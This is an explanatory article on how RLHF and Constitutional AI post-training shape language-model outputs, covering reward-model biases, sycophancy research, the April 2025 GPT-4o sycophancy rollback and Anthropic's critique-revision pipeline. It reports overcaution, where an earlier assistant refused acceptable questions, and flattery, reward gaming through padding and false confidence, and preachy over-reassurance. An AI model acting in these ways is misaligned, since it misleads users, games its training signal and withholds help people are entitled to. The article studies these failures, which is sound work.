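# How RLHF and Constitutional AI shape what language models write and what they avoid

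## What RLHF and Constitutional AI change in a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Constitutional AI turn a language model, a program that predicts text, into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. In both methods, the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The main difference is that RLHF bases the grades on people's comparisons of answers, while Constitutional AI bases some of them on the judgments of an AI model that applies a list of written principles. Developers use both methods to make models helpful and to keep harmful material out of their answers. The resulting models also show unintended habits, and they tend to give much the same answer each time to a request that has many good answers.

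### Answers as probabilities

A language model has no stock of finished answers. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer ends. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole answer. For a prompt x and an answer y consisting of tokens y₁ to yₙ:

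π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here π is the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. If a hundred people send the same prompt, each gets an answer drawn from that distribution. The probabilities in π determine which kinds of answers the model writes often and which it avoids.

Developers first train the model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering it. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of France and getting back more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because one quiz question usually follows another in the training text. Similarly, a base model given the request "write a story" may produce a story, but it may also produce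 a second writing exercise or a teacher's note about the word limit. Comparisons between the variety of a base model's output and that of a finished assistant need to account for this, because some of the base model's variety comes from responses nobody wants.

### The usual order of training

Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers take prompts with good example answers and raise the probability of each next token in those answers. By imitating the examples, the model learns to answer a prompt instead of continuing it. The examples come from varied sources. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired contractors to write them, which produced about 13,000 training prompts. Chang, Cheng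 and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, a post-training recipe from Amazon, used nine million examples from 17 public datasets. Several of those datasets contain answers by other developers' models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. A model trained on such data could pick up another model's habits by imitation, before anyone scores its own answers.

The next stage uses grades of answers that the model itself writes. A grader only has to tell a better answer from a worse one, so this stage can teach things that no one can demonstrate for SFT.

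RLHF produces the grades in two steps. First, people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which is better, and each judgement yields a preference pair. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements so that it can score any answer, including the vast majority that no person will read. During training, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty, with strength β, discourages the policy from moving away from the model it started as. RLHF therefore adds to SFT a steady pressure towards answers that the reward model scores highly, and those scores are predictions of what a particular set of people would choose.

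Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, replaces some of the human judgements used in RLHF with judgements from an AI model. In the original version, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model revises its own harmful answers using written principles, and SFT on the revised answers follows. Then an AI model reads pairs of answers alongside a principle and picks the less harmful one. The remaining steps are the same as in RLHF, with a reward model (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model) and reinforcement learning against it. Reinforcement learning on AI labels is called RLAIF. Bai and colleagues used AI labels only for harmlessness, in about 183,000 comparisons, and kept about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. The assistant whose answers they revised had also been trained with RLHF.

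Two other techniques are used at this stage of training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes another option, in which an AI judge marks each explicit criterion in a rubric separately. No program can check whether a story is good, so any grades for stories have to come from people or an AI judge.

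### Output types and suppression

An output type is a class of answers sharing a feature, such as refusals, long lists, flattery, a political stance, or stories in which the dog dies. The probability of an output type A is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it:

π(A | x) = Σ π(y | x), over all answers y in A

Suppression is a fall in that probability through training, whether or not anyone intended it.

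Rewarding some answers makes others less likely, because probabilities must add up to one. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known result that, with a reward and a KL penalty, the best possible policy is the starting distribution reweighted to favor high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. Suppose half of a model's stories end happily and half sadly, and raters slightly prefer the happy ones. If training raises happy endings to 90%, sad endings fall to 10%, even though no rater objected to sad endings as such.

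Bhalla and colleagues note that if a behaviour is too improbable after SFT, later training has too little to reweight and can almost never bring it out without damaging the model's other abilities. A reward also seldom reflects only what its designers intended, because any feature that happens to accompany the preferred answers earns reward too. In one case this seems to have reduced safety, presumably unintentionally. Models that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) less well than the SFT model did.

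### Three outcomes for "write a story"

Base models train on web text that includes abuse and pornography, so some of their continuations will include it too. Fine-tuning should make such stories rare. This is intended suppression, and few people who type "write a story" would want the lost material back. But suppression can go too far and cause over-refusal, the refusal of an acceptable request, as when a model turns down a murder mystery because it contains a murder.

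Training can also make some acceptable stories rare. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developer released a copy from every stage of training. They drew sixteen answers to each creative-writing prompt and estimated how many effectively different stories each set contained. The estimate was 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the two fully post-trained models. Yet an AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Versions that went straight from the base model to RLVR kept nearly all of the variety, but they won only about half of their comparisons, which suggests that the quality of their stories had improved little.

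A large loss of this sort is usually called diversity collapse or mode collapse. The Olmo result doesn't establish the effect of RLHF, because neither post-trained model had gone through reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to human preferences. Both were trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR.

The third possibility is that a model fails to write a kind of story even when users ask for it. For example, a user requests a bleak ending with no moral, and the model writes a consoling one, even after a second, firmer request. This concerns steerability, which is how reliably a model produces a view or style on explicit request. The first two outcomes concern default behaviour, which is what a model does when the prompt leaves the matter open. A model can have very narrow defaults and excellent steerability, in which case users can get the stories it doesn't write by default if they think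 to ask.

It is hard to tell by sampling alone whether a model has lost a kind of output or only produces it rarely. If one story in 10,000 has a bleak ending, there is about a 90% chance that a batch of 1,000 contains none (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). Verma found a related problem in small-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The share of tasks that the model got right at the first attempt rose by about two percentage points, while the share it got right at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. On some tasks, correct answers had become too rare to appear in 64 attempts, but we can't conclude from this that the model had lost them. A standard language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so "can no longer produce" has to mean that no reasonable request elicits the answer.

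Saying that a model "prefers" happy endings means here that it makes them more probable than the alternatives. This does not imply that the model has wants or feelings, and counting story endings provides no evidence either way. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) leave open whether Claude has anything of that sort and call its moral status deeply uncertain.

### From video clips to mixed pipelines

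RLHF began outside language modelling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train software agents on tasks whose rewards were hard to write down, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on its scores while people continued to compare new clips. Teaching the backflip took about an hour of human time. Across the experiments, which also included Atari games, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The method was attractive because people can recognise a good backflip without being able to perform or program one, just as they can often recognise a good story without being able to write one.

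Researchers first applied RLHF to summarising text and continuing it in a given style. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended it to the general range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI, which they illustrate with "Write a story about a wise frog". About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values at large. Judges who compare answers to the same prompt can also say which is better without noticing repetition across many answers, such as a hundred frog stories all set by the same pond.

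Constitutional AI, from the same year, was partly meant to fix evasiveness in Anthropic's earlier RLHF assistant. That assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues attributed this to their crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts. They found that the new model was virtually never evasive and instead explained its objections. It is unclear how much of this change came from the AI labels, because the models also differed in other ways. The new model began reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning on revised answers, while the RLHF models in the comparison began from a pre-trained model. The old human labels also probably favoured evasion, because the instructions had simply asked for the more harmless answer.

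Training recipes from 2025 and 2026 combine these methods freely, and RLVR makes up a large part of many of them. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports gains from each of SFT, DPO and RLVR in its reasoning model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that ends in RLVR and omits RLHF, on the grounds that a program can check every training prompt and a reward model would only add noise. Chang and colleagues run eight stages: SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and instruction-following, then three stages for agents that use tools, and finally RLHF. They put RLHF last because its reward is the easiest to game, and a late start shortens the model's exposure to it. This stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%, below the 60.3% scored by the official assistant built on the same base model. Although Chang and colleagues call the stage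 RLHF, they commissioned no new human annotation and describe its reward as a judge on an open-ended objective.

Anthropic's practice has also changed since 2022, when its constitution was a set of sixteen short principles. *Claude’s new constitution*, from January 2026, presents a long document that explains its reasons. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training, to generate example conversations and to rank responses. The company has also trained Claude on AI-written documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, in a form that resembles ordinary pre-training text. The constitution can therefore influence a current Claude model through text prediction, imitation and scoring, and a habit in the model's stories is not enough to identify which of these produced it.

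## Collecting human comparisons and the habits they reward

A developer who collects preference pairs has to choose the raters, who may be contractors, crowdworkers or ordinary users, and word the question put to them. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the developer must also decide how to check the raters' work and how to combine their judgments when they disagree.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compares three public datasets whose makers collected preferences in different ways. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the answer they would find more helpful if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, records users' votes on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment was designed to capture differences in values, and its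 raters, who came from five countries, saw four answers at a time.

A preference pair usually records which answer the rater chose but not why. A rater who picked an answer because it was correct produces the same data as one who picked it because it looked thorough.

### From choices to scores

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model, replacing its next-token output with a single number, the score r(x, y). They fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

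P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all preference pairs.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B. The best fit makes the predicted probability 0.6, so the score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A 75% majority gives a gap of about 1.10, and a 99% majority gives about 4.60. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would change none of the predicted choices, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to that prompt.

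A gap of 0.41 can arise when 60% of raters strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, or when everyone is close to indifferent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a single score discards information about whether raters disagreed.

Most datasets contain too few judgements of any one pair to estimate such a percentage, so the reward model has to generalise across pairs. It does this by finding features that tend to separate chosen answers from rejected ones, whether or not the raters cared about those features.

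### Rewards that nobody asked for

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a collection of preference data behind many open reward models. When only one answer was a list, human raters chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that used only formatting would therefore give lists a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), about 0.64. When only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time.

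Answers with lists or jargon may also be better in other ways, so these percentages don't show that people like those features. To isolate each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues used a counterfactual design. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add one feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other because any side effects of rewriting should affect both. They made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers themselves judged the vagueness pairs, which used questions about language processing research.

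They then scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data. The reward models gave the padded answer the higher score in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models favoured the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, and they disagreed with the majority of people in more than half of the pairs on both vagueness and jargon. They favoured lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people did so at about the same rate.

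For sycophancy, people chose the more flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Despite these similar rates, the reward models and the human majority disagreed on 40.6% of individual pairs, where two judges choosing at random would disagree on 50%. The three general-purpose models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges picked the flattering answer much more often, roughly 75–85% of the time.

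The jargon figures show how a reward model can learn to favor a feature that raters dislike. In the ordinary training data, raters chose answers with jargon slightly more often than not, but they mostly rejected jargon when it was the only difference between two answers. A plausible reason is that people who know a subject use its vocabulary, so in ordinary data jargon tends to accompany knowledge. The reward model is trained only on which answer won, so it can end up rewarding the vocabulary itself. The percentages are rough because each feature was tested on 100 synthetic pairs, all of them single questions in English, but the gaps for length and jargon are large.

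### Newer reward models have different biases

Developers of reward models have known about the length problem for years, and many now curate their data to remove it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one then leading a standard benchmark. They prepared three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a short correct one (171 words on average), a wordy correct one (477) and an incorrect one (184). An older model rewarded wordiness, but several newer ones penalised it so heavily that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

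All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. On average, they ranked the correct answer first 22.6% less often when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When both answers were wrong, they still favoured the one stated without hesitation. This rewards a policy for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model already gave the right answer its highest score. They then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models now favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. The scores also rose or fell slightly with an answer's resemblance to the writing of particular language models. (Human raters have a taste for familiar text too, which matters more once optimisation begins.)

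Fein and colleagues reduced the length and uncertainty biases by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activations that tracked each feature and removing it. This method failed for sycophancy because whatever they removed to stop the model from rewarding agreement with mistaken users also reduced its reward for agreeing with users who were right.

### Why fixing one bias can strengthen another

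A policy trained on a corrected reward still moves towards whatever scores highest. If the correction removes one way to score highly, training can push the policy further towards another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this "reward bias substitution" in their paper *Reward Bias Substitution*.

To shorten a small Llama model's answers, researchers subtracted zero, four or eight points from its reward for every hundred tokens during reinforcement learning. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but it also raised the model's average stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the damage.

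The likely explanation is that reward models already give hedging lower scores, so once length is penalized too, dropping "I think" or "possibly" raises the reward both by removing a hedge and by shortening the answer. The experiment doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from dropping hedges and how much from having less room to work out an answer. It also used only one policy and one reward model, although Lamparth and colleagues repeated each setting with four random seeds.

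Answer length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues looked at eight models' answers to Reddit users whom the community had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour siding with the user, although they found no significant change in sycophancy in their own training runs.

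Developers can easily miss a substitution because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, while the policy they then train will write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward can succeed with one starting model and fail with another. They propose optimising against the corrected reward, if only briefly, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together with correctness. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve were shown to improve results on the optimised outputs, but without measurements of the other features.

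### How agreement becomes a score

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user who should be corrected. The usual explanation is that raters like agreement, the reward model learns this preference, and the policy then learns to agree. The evidence partly supports each step.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether raters favour agreement, using an AI grader to assess how far each answer sided with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. In HH-RLHF, raters chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points, and the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Without the ties, raters in HH-RLHF chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the example above.

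Much of this preference for agreement is harmless, since it was often strongest where the user was right. The datasets differ more when the user is wrong. For unsound claims about morality or personal relationships, agreement had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and a disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment. So the preference depends heavily on who is rating and what they have been told to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that rewarding justified agreement may still train a reward model to favor agreement whether or not the user is right.

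*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this happens. For a prompt that contains a false belief, the paper divides the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Only comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one can create a score gap between the two groups. Shapira and colleagues convert the raters' split on each such comparison into log-odds in favor of the endorsing answer, as in the Bradley-Terry example, and average the results. If the average is above zero, a reward model that fits the raters perfectly will score endorsing answers higher on average.

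The side that wins more comparisons can still have the lower average score. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the endorsing answer in nine comparisons out of ten, and 99% prefer the correction in the tenth. In log-odds, the nine narrow wins for endorsement contribute about 0.20 each, or 1.81 in total, while the one large loss contributes −4.60, so its average is negative. Raters who mildly prefer agreement therefore do less harm if they react strongly to serious errors.

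The next step is from the score to the policy. If p is the starting model's probability of endorsing the false belief, Δ is the average score advantage of endorsing it, and the optimisation is light, then

change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × Δ / β

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. A model that endorses the belief half the time has p(1 − p) = 0.25. If the model endorses it only 1% of the time, the factor is about 0.01, and the same reward gap moves it 25 times less. Training therefore does the most damage on questions where the model was already unsure. Under stronger optimisation, average scores are no longer enough to predict the direction, because a few answers with extreme scores can dominate.

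Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are by generating 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of factual questions that included a user's mistake. Public reward models gave endorsement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsement scored higher and fell on the others. This supports the proposed mechanism, but it also means that on most of these prompts optimisation made the model more likely to correct the mistake.

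### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened. The company finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

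The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its preliminary assessment, OpenAI said that this reward and other changes, including better use of fresh data and of ChatGPT's memory of its users, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI did not publish a test that removed one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

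OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the user results. Those results came partly from thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users tend to reward agreement, such a test will favour the same fault that the training signal encourages. OpenAI has since said it will treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the user metrics are good.

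### How much sycophancy comes from raters

Rater preferences are probably not the main source of sycophancy in every model. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on every major training stage of three open model families, Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. After SFT alone, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the test of agreement with users' opinions, Olmo 3's score rose most during RLVR.

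All three families used DPO or a variant of it for preference training, so the results are weaker evidence about RLHF proper. A sizeable part of their SFT data also came from larger models that had been through preference training, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this data could have passed on some of the raters' preference for agreement.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that sycophancy covers two habits with different origins. They tested 13 model versions from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. Every base model shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt had asserted, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. This is a reasonable habit to learn from human text. The second habit, giving way when a user says "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", was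 largely absent from base models but appeared in every post-trained one.

Yang and colleagues did find base models abandoning correct answers under pressure, but their test used up to four increasingly elaborate rebuttals, with justifications and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues used a bare objection. An argument gives a model that predicts text more reason to change its answer than a bare objection does. Together, the studies suggest that preference training can strengthen sycophancy, and did so in some models, but that it often works on a habit already present.

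### What a developer can change

The easiest thing to change is the question raters are asked. Coyne says raters can stand in for the designers, provide evidence about some fact, or decide on behalf of the public. "Which best fits company policy?" suits raters standing in for the designers, and "Given what you know, is this true?" suits raters providing evidence. A general question such as "Which do you prefer?" has raters judge truth, tone and appearance all at once. Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate dimensions, each with suitable raters. To reduce sycophancy, a developer could have knowledgeable people judge whether an answer is correct and a broader group judge its tone. Careless wording can also lead raters to reward the wrong thing, as with the evasive answers in Anthropic's early data.

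The choice of raters also affects which answers are rewarded. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts will reward sycophancy more, because they share the mistakes in those prompts. The figures for false moral claims in Chatbot Arena are consistent with this, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to test it. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who screens raters for consistency therefore changes what the model learns about harm, and may want to check which raters this removes.

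A developer can also correct the data or the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose auditing preference data by type of claim and reweighting it, so that most of the reward for agreement doesn't come from cases where users are wrong. Other audits look for effects of the data that nobody suspected. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the unwanted feature had been artificially added to the rejected answer, which cut average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but they have not tested it in training. The penalty also needs a reliable way to detect answers that endorse a false belief and, like a length penalty, could shift the training pressure to other features.

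All these corrections assume that the feature is a fault, but people do want some of these features. Raters favoured lists about as strongly as the reward models did, even when list formatting was the only difference. Longer answers are sometimes longer because they are more complete, and a user who is right deserves agreement. Removing a feature that carries real information about quality makes a reward model worse. The correction by Bharadwaj and colleagues may be an example. It raised disagreement with people on lists from 12.6% to 17.3%, although with so few pairs the rise could be chance.

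The objection is weak for jargon and padding, which people mostly rejected once they could see them in isolation, but it is harder to answer for flattery. The users who tried the GPT-4o update before release liked it, and presumably meant it. Ghafouri and colleagues would ask whether such a preference is stable over time and under different wordings, which one thumbs-up cannot show. Even a stable preference may belong to only some of the users. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, that a single default could not suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. Similarly, if 60% of raters enjoy flattery, a reward model fitted to pooled choices gives flattery the higher score for everyone.

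## Replacing human judgements with written principles

In Constitutional AI, developers write down principles for preferring one answer to another, giving the reasons that preference pairs leave out, and a language model applies them to individual answers. Bai and colleagues hoped this would make the aims of training easier to inspect, since people can read sixteen short principles but can't work out what tens of thousands of human labels collectively reward. The language model still has to interpret the principles, and its interpretation can produce habits that they don't mention.

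### Draft, critique and revision

The first stage produces examples for SFT. It starts with an assistant that has had RLHF for helpfulness but no training against harm, so it goes along with many bad requests. Bai and colleagues gave this assistant about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written some 42,000 of them while trying to bait earlier models, and a language model generated the rest. Each prompt then went through the same steps:

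1. The assistant writes a draft answer.
2. The software picks one of sixteen principles at random. Each principle has two halves, a request for a critique and a request for a revision. The assistant reads the first half and criticises its own draft.
3. The assistant reads the second half and rewrites the answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with a new random principle each time, until there are four revisions.

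One prompt was a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The assistant's draft recommended going at busy times and taking small items such as candy, gum and batteries. In its first critique, the assistant objected that this was practical help with a crime, and its first revision advised against theft and suggested food banks and assistance programmes. It identified nothing to correct in the second critique. In the third, it wrote that the response needed firmer discouragement, so it added a plea not to commit a crime to the third revision.

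In the fourth critique, the assistant wrote that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nothing in the prompt suggested that a child had written it. The principle, drawn at random, was almost certainly the one about "anything that may be inappropriate for young children", which includes the instruction "Please rewrite the assistant response to make it more age-appropriate for children." As a result, the fourth revision was simpler and more moralising. It no longer mentioned the law and ended by telling the user to treat others ethically and respectfully.

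The example is fairly typical. Bai and colleagues found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content and that later ones changed much less. When they scored the answers with reward models trained on human data, harmlessness scores rose with each revision while helpfulness scores fell. The critiques themselves were often inaccurate or overstated. Asking for a revision without a critique gave worse scores in small models but made no noticeable difference in large ones. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

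They then trained a base model on the revisions from all four rounds. To keep it helpful, they also trained it on the original assistant's answers to about 135,000 ordinary requests, with two answers per request. Crowdworkers judged the resulting SFT model less harmful than the original assistant, but more harmful than a model trained with RLHF to be both helpful and harmless.

### AI labels for pairs of answers

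In the second stage, the SFT model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model compares them. The feedback model, usually a base model, receives the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and a principle from a second list of sixteen. One principle begins, "Which of these assistant responses exhibits less harmful and more acceptable behavior?" The text ends just before the choice between A and B, and the researchers record the probability the feedback model gives each letter as the next token.

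Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.45 and B a probability of 0.15, with the rest going to other tokens. Rescaling the two to add up to one gives A a label of q = 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. The reward model then trains on a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that accepts fractions:

loss = −q ln σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) − (1 − q) ln σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A))

For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the score gap equals ln(q/(1 − q)), here about 1.10. The gap would be the same if 75% of human raters preferred one response.

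A fractional label like this is called a soft label. A hard label would round 0.75 up to 1, and the loss on that pair would keep falling however large the gap grew. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels. They suspected this was because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 75% probability were right about 75% of the time.

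Large feedback models were better at identifying the better answer when they reasoned in writing before choosing. But the reasoning usually ended by stating which answer was better, so the probability the model then assigned to each answer was close to 0 or 1 even when the two were nearly equal. Policies trained on these labels learned to give more extreme answers.

The remedy was to clamp the labels, which means replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly, and 40–60% helped more. An unclamped label of 99% corresponds to a target gap of 4.60 between the two answers' scores, while the narrower range limits the target gap to about 0.41. The drawback is that a flagrantly harmful answer and a slightly rude one can get the same label, so the reward model learns which answer is better but little about how much better. It can still score two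 answers far apart when they differ in several ways, because small preferences add up.

### What the sixteen principles had in common

Several of the principles for comparing answers are near-duplicates, but others are quite specific. One favours the answer that sounds most like a wise and peaceful person such as Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi, and another favours family-friendly answers. If a developer used only the first of these, every label would reward sounding like King or Gandhi. If the developer instead drew a principle at random for each pair of answers, the labels would consistently reward a feature only if many principles favoured it. Bai and colleagues found that random draws produced a noticeably more robust reward model than a single principle did.

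Drawing principles at random does not cancel out preferences that the principles share. Nearly all sixteen favor answers that are less harmful, more ethical or more polite, and none favors answers that are shorter, funnier or blunter. The human labels for helpfulness might reward brevity, humor or bluntness, but the harmlessness labels would do so only by accident.

Bai and colleagues also expected a longer list of principles to produce more varied revisions, which would give reinforcement learning more kinds of answer to choose from. In their tests, the length of the list had no significant effect on harmlessness scores. They state in the main text that they did not measure variety, although a figure caption presents greater diversity as a finding. Finding out whether RLAIF preserves a range of ideas would require directly counting the different ideas in a model's answers.

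The shared preferences became obvious when training went on too long. Over-trained models responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock reassurance to most of their answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". In one example, a user asked whether white people were superior to other races. The model firmly rejected the idea, then told the user that it was normal to wonder and that they were worthy as they were. Reassurance like this could fit almost any sensitive conversation, so if the reward model scores it even slightly higher, the policy can increase its reward by adding it nearly everywhere.

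To discourage such answers, Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles, for example by instructing the feedback model to avoid answers that were "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". Judging by samples, they thought this helped, but it did not eliminate such answers. In one published example, a user asked whether you can trust Asians. The new model rejected the stereotype, but it also suggested therapy and encouraged the user, who had not mentioned employing anyone, to become an equal opportunity employer.

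### Why the new model was less evasive

The published samples also show the Constitutional AI model answering questions that the older RLHF model refused. Asked about the best career path for a woman, the older model said it was unable to respond. The new model recommended any career she was passionate about, whether or not men dominated it, and discussed benefits such as flexibility. Asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the older model again refused to answer, while the new one described racial bias in the American justice system. Both models gave advice and suggested sources of help when asked about depression and domestic violence.

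Bai and colleagues support their description of the new model as "virtually never evasive" with samples like these rather than a count of evasive answers. To measure overall preference, they had crowdworkers hold conversations in which two models answered each message, and choose the better answer each time. They calculated Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess, from about 10,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,000 for harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, the Constitutional AI models scored higher on harmlessness than the RLHF models.

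The comparison was an imperfect test of AI labels against human ones. The older model's human labels probably favoured evasion, but Bai and colleagues told the later evaluators to prefer an answer that engaged with the question if both were equally harmless, so the older model was judged by a different standard from the one it was trained on. The evaluators also came from a different contractor. By contrast, the AI labels came from principles that the researchers had revised with the new aim in mind.

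The results suggest that the change of instructions mattered. The older model's harmlessness rating fell later in RLHF training, and Bai and colleagues suspected that evaluators were marking it down for growing evasiveness. But it became steadily less harmful throughout training according to their other measure, a model trained to predict how harmful people would rate a conversation on a scale from 0 to 4. The evaluators' dislike of evasion probably explains at least some of the older model's poor showing against the new one.

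SFT may also have contributed, since only the new model was trained on the revised answers, which were rarely evasive. A fairer test would collect new human labels under the later instructions and start both models from the same SFT checkpoint. The experiment shows that developers can train an assistant that is both engaging and relatively harmless without human labels for harm, but without that test it does not show that AI feedback is inherently less evasive than human feedback.

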